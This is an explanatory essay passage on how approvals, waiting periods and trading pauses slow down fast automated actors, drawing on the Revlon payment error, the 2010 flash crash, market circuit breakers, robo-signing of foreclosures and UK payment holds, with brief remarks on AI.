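Suppose two people check every payment, and each independently misses 10 percent of the fraudulent ones. Only 1 percent will get past both. An operator who can make 200 attempts still has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through. But if the bank blocks the operator after the first rejection, the chance is only 1 percent, because the first attempt will almost certainly fail. A second signature is therefore a much stronger defence against a large number of attempts if each rejection has consequences.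 (This assumes the bank can recognise the same operator under another name.)

Required approvals also offer little protection if the people giving them don't understand what they are approving. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Three people approved the transaction, but they misunderstood the bank's software, which sent nearly $900 million instead. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank won the right to recover it only two years later, on appeal.

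Waiting periods give people who weren't involved a chance to object. Companies planning a large merger in the United States usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. A fast AI can do far more thinking than its opponents in that time, but its operator still can't complete the merger early. The opponents can also use the delay to say no, which Luuk's simulated approvals left out.

A waiting period is useful only if someone is looking for problems during it. If reviewers have a 50 percent chance of noticing a problem each day, they will catch half of the problems in a one-day wait and 99 percent in a seven-day wait.

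### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial markets have more experience than most institutions with machines that act faster than people can respond. On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started an automated sale of about $4.1 billion in futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. US regulators found that the program sold faster when trading was busier, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which made the market look even busier.

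The Dow Jones index, already down that day, fell about 600 more points in five minutes. At its lowest, it was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, for the day. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny. The Dow then regained most of the 600 points in about 20 minutes.

At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and prices rose soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for people to confer, but it broke the loop between the programs and gave buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

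The legal response was far slower. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

Within weeks of the crash, regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10 percent in five minutes. In 2013, they replaced the pauses with limits on how far a share price can move from its recent average. They also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market, so a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now usually stops trading for 15 minutes. The 2010 crash would have triggered this stop, because the index was down by as much as 8.6 percent.

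A pause has to apply to everybody to work. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had its own rules for slowing trading in a share whose price moved too fast, but traders could send their orders to other exchanges that kept trading at full speed. Similarly, a bank that took a day to check large payments while its competitors took a second might lose its customers before the checks had stopped a single theft.

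Pauses can also make things worse. In January 2016, China began stopping its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closing them for the day after a 7 percent fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the markets closed. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, once within half an hour of opening, and regulators then dropped the scheme. American halts in March 2020 caused no such panic, but they didn't stop prices from falling, since investors had good reason to worry about the pandemic.

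### Ten thousand signatures a month

Slow steps cost money every day, while the disaster they guard against may never happen, so companies have a reason to remove them. Until 1995, buyers and sellers of US shares had five business days to exchange the shares and the money. The limit fell to three days that year, then to two in 2017 and one in 2024. A shorter limit reduces the risk that one side goes bankrupt while the other is waiting, but it also leaves much less time to find a mistake before the money moves.

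A required step can also remain in the rules after people have stopped doing it properly. In many American states, a lender needs a court's permission to take someone's home. In 2010, an employee of GMAC Mortgage admitted signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute, without checking that they were accurate. Staff at other large lenders had done the same. Several lenders suspended foreclosures when this came out, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement.

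AI would make this problem worse if it produced more requests and nobody hired more people to approve them. It could help an honest approver by checking the facts in each document before they sign off. The outcome will depend partly on who bears the loss when an approval turns out to be worthless.

Governments can bring delays back. British banks have offered almost instant payments since 2008, which made it easier for fraudsters to disappear with stolen money. In 2023, customers lost about £460 million to scams that tricked them into sending the money themselves. Since October 2024, banks that suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer while they investigate.
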